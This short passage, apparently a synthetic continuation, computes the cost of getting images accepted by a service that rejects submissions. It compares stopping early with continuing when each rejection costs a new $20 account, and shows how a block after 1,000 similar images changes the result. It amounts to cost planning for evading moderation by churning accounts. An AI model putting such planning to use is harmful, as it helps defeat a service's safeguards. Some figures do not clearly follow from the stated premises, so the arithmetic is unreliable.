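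Continuing becomes cheaper than stopping early once a rejection costs more than about $2.20. If each rejection requires a new $20 account, an accepted image costs an average of $82.50 when stopping early and $13.33 when continuing. But if the service also blocks any account that sends more than 1,000 similar images, continuing takes ten accounts per image, which adds about $200 to each attempt and makes stopping early cheaper again.
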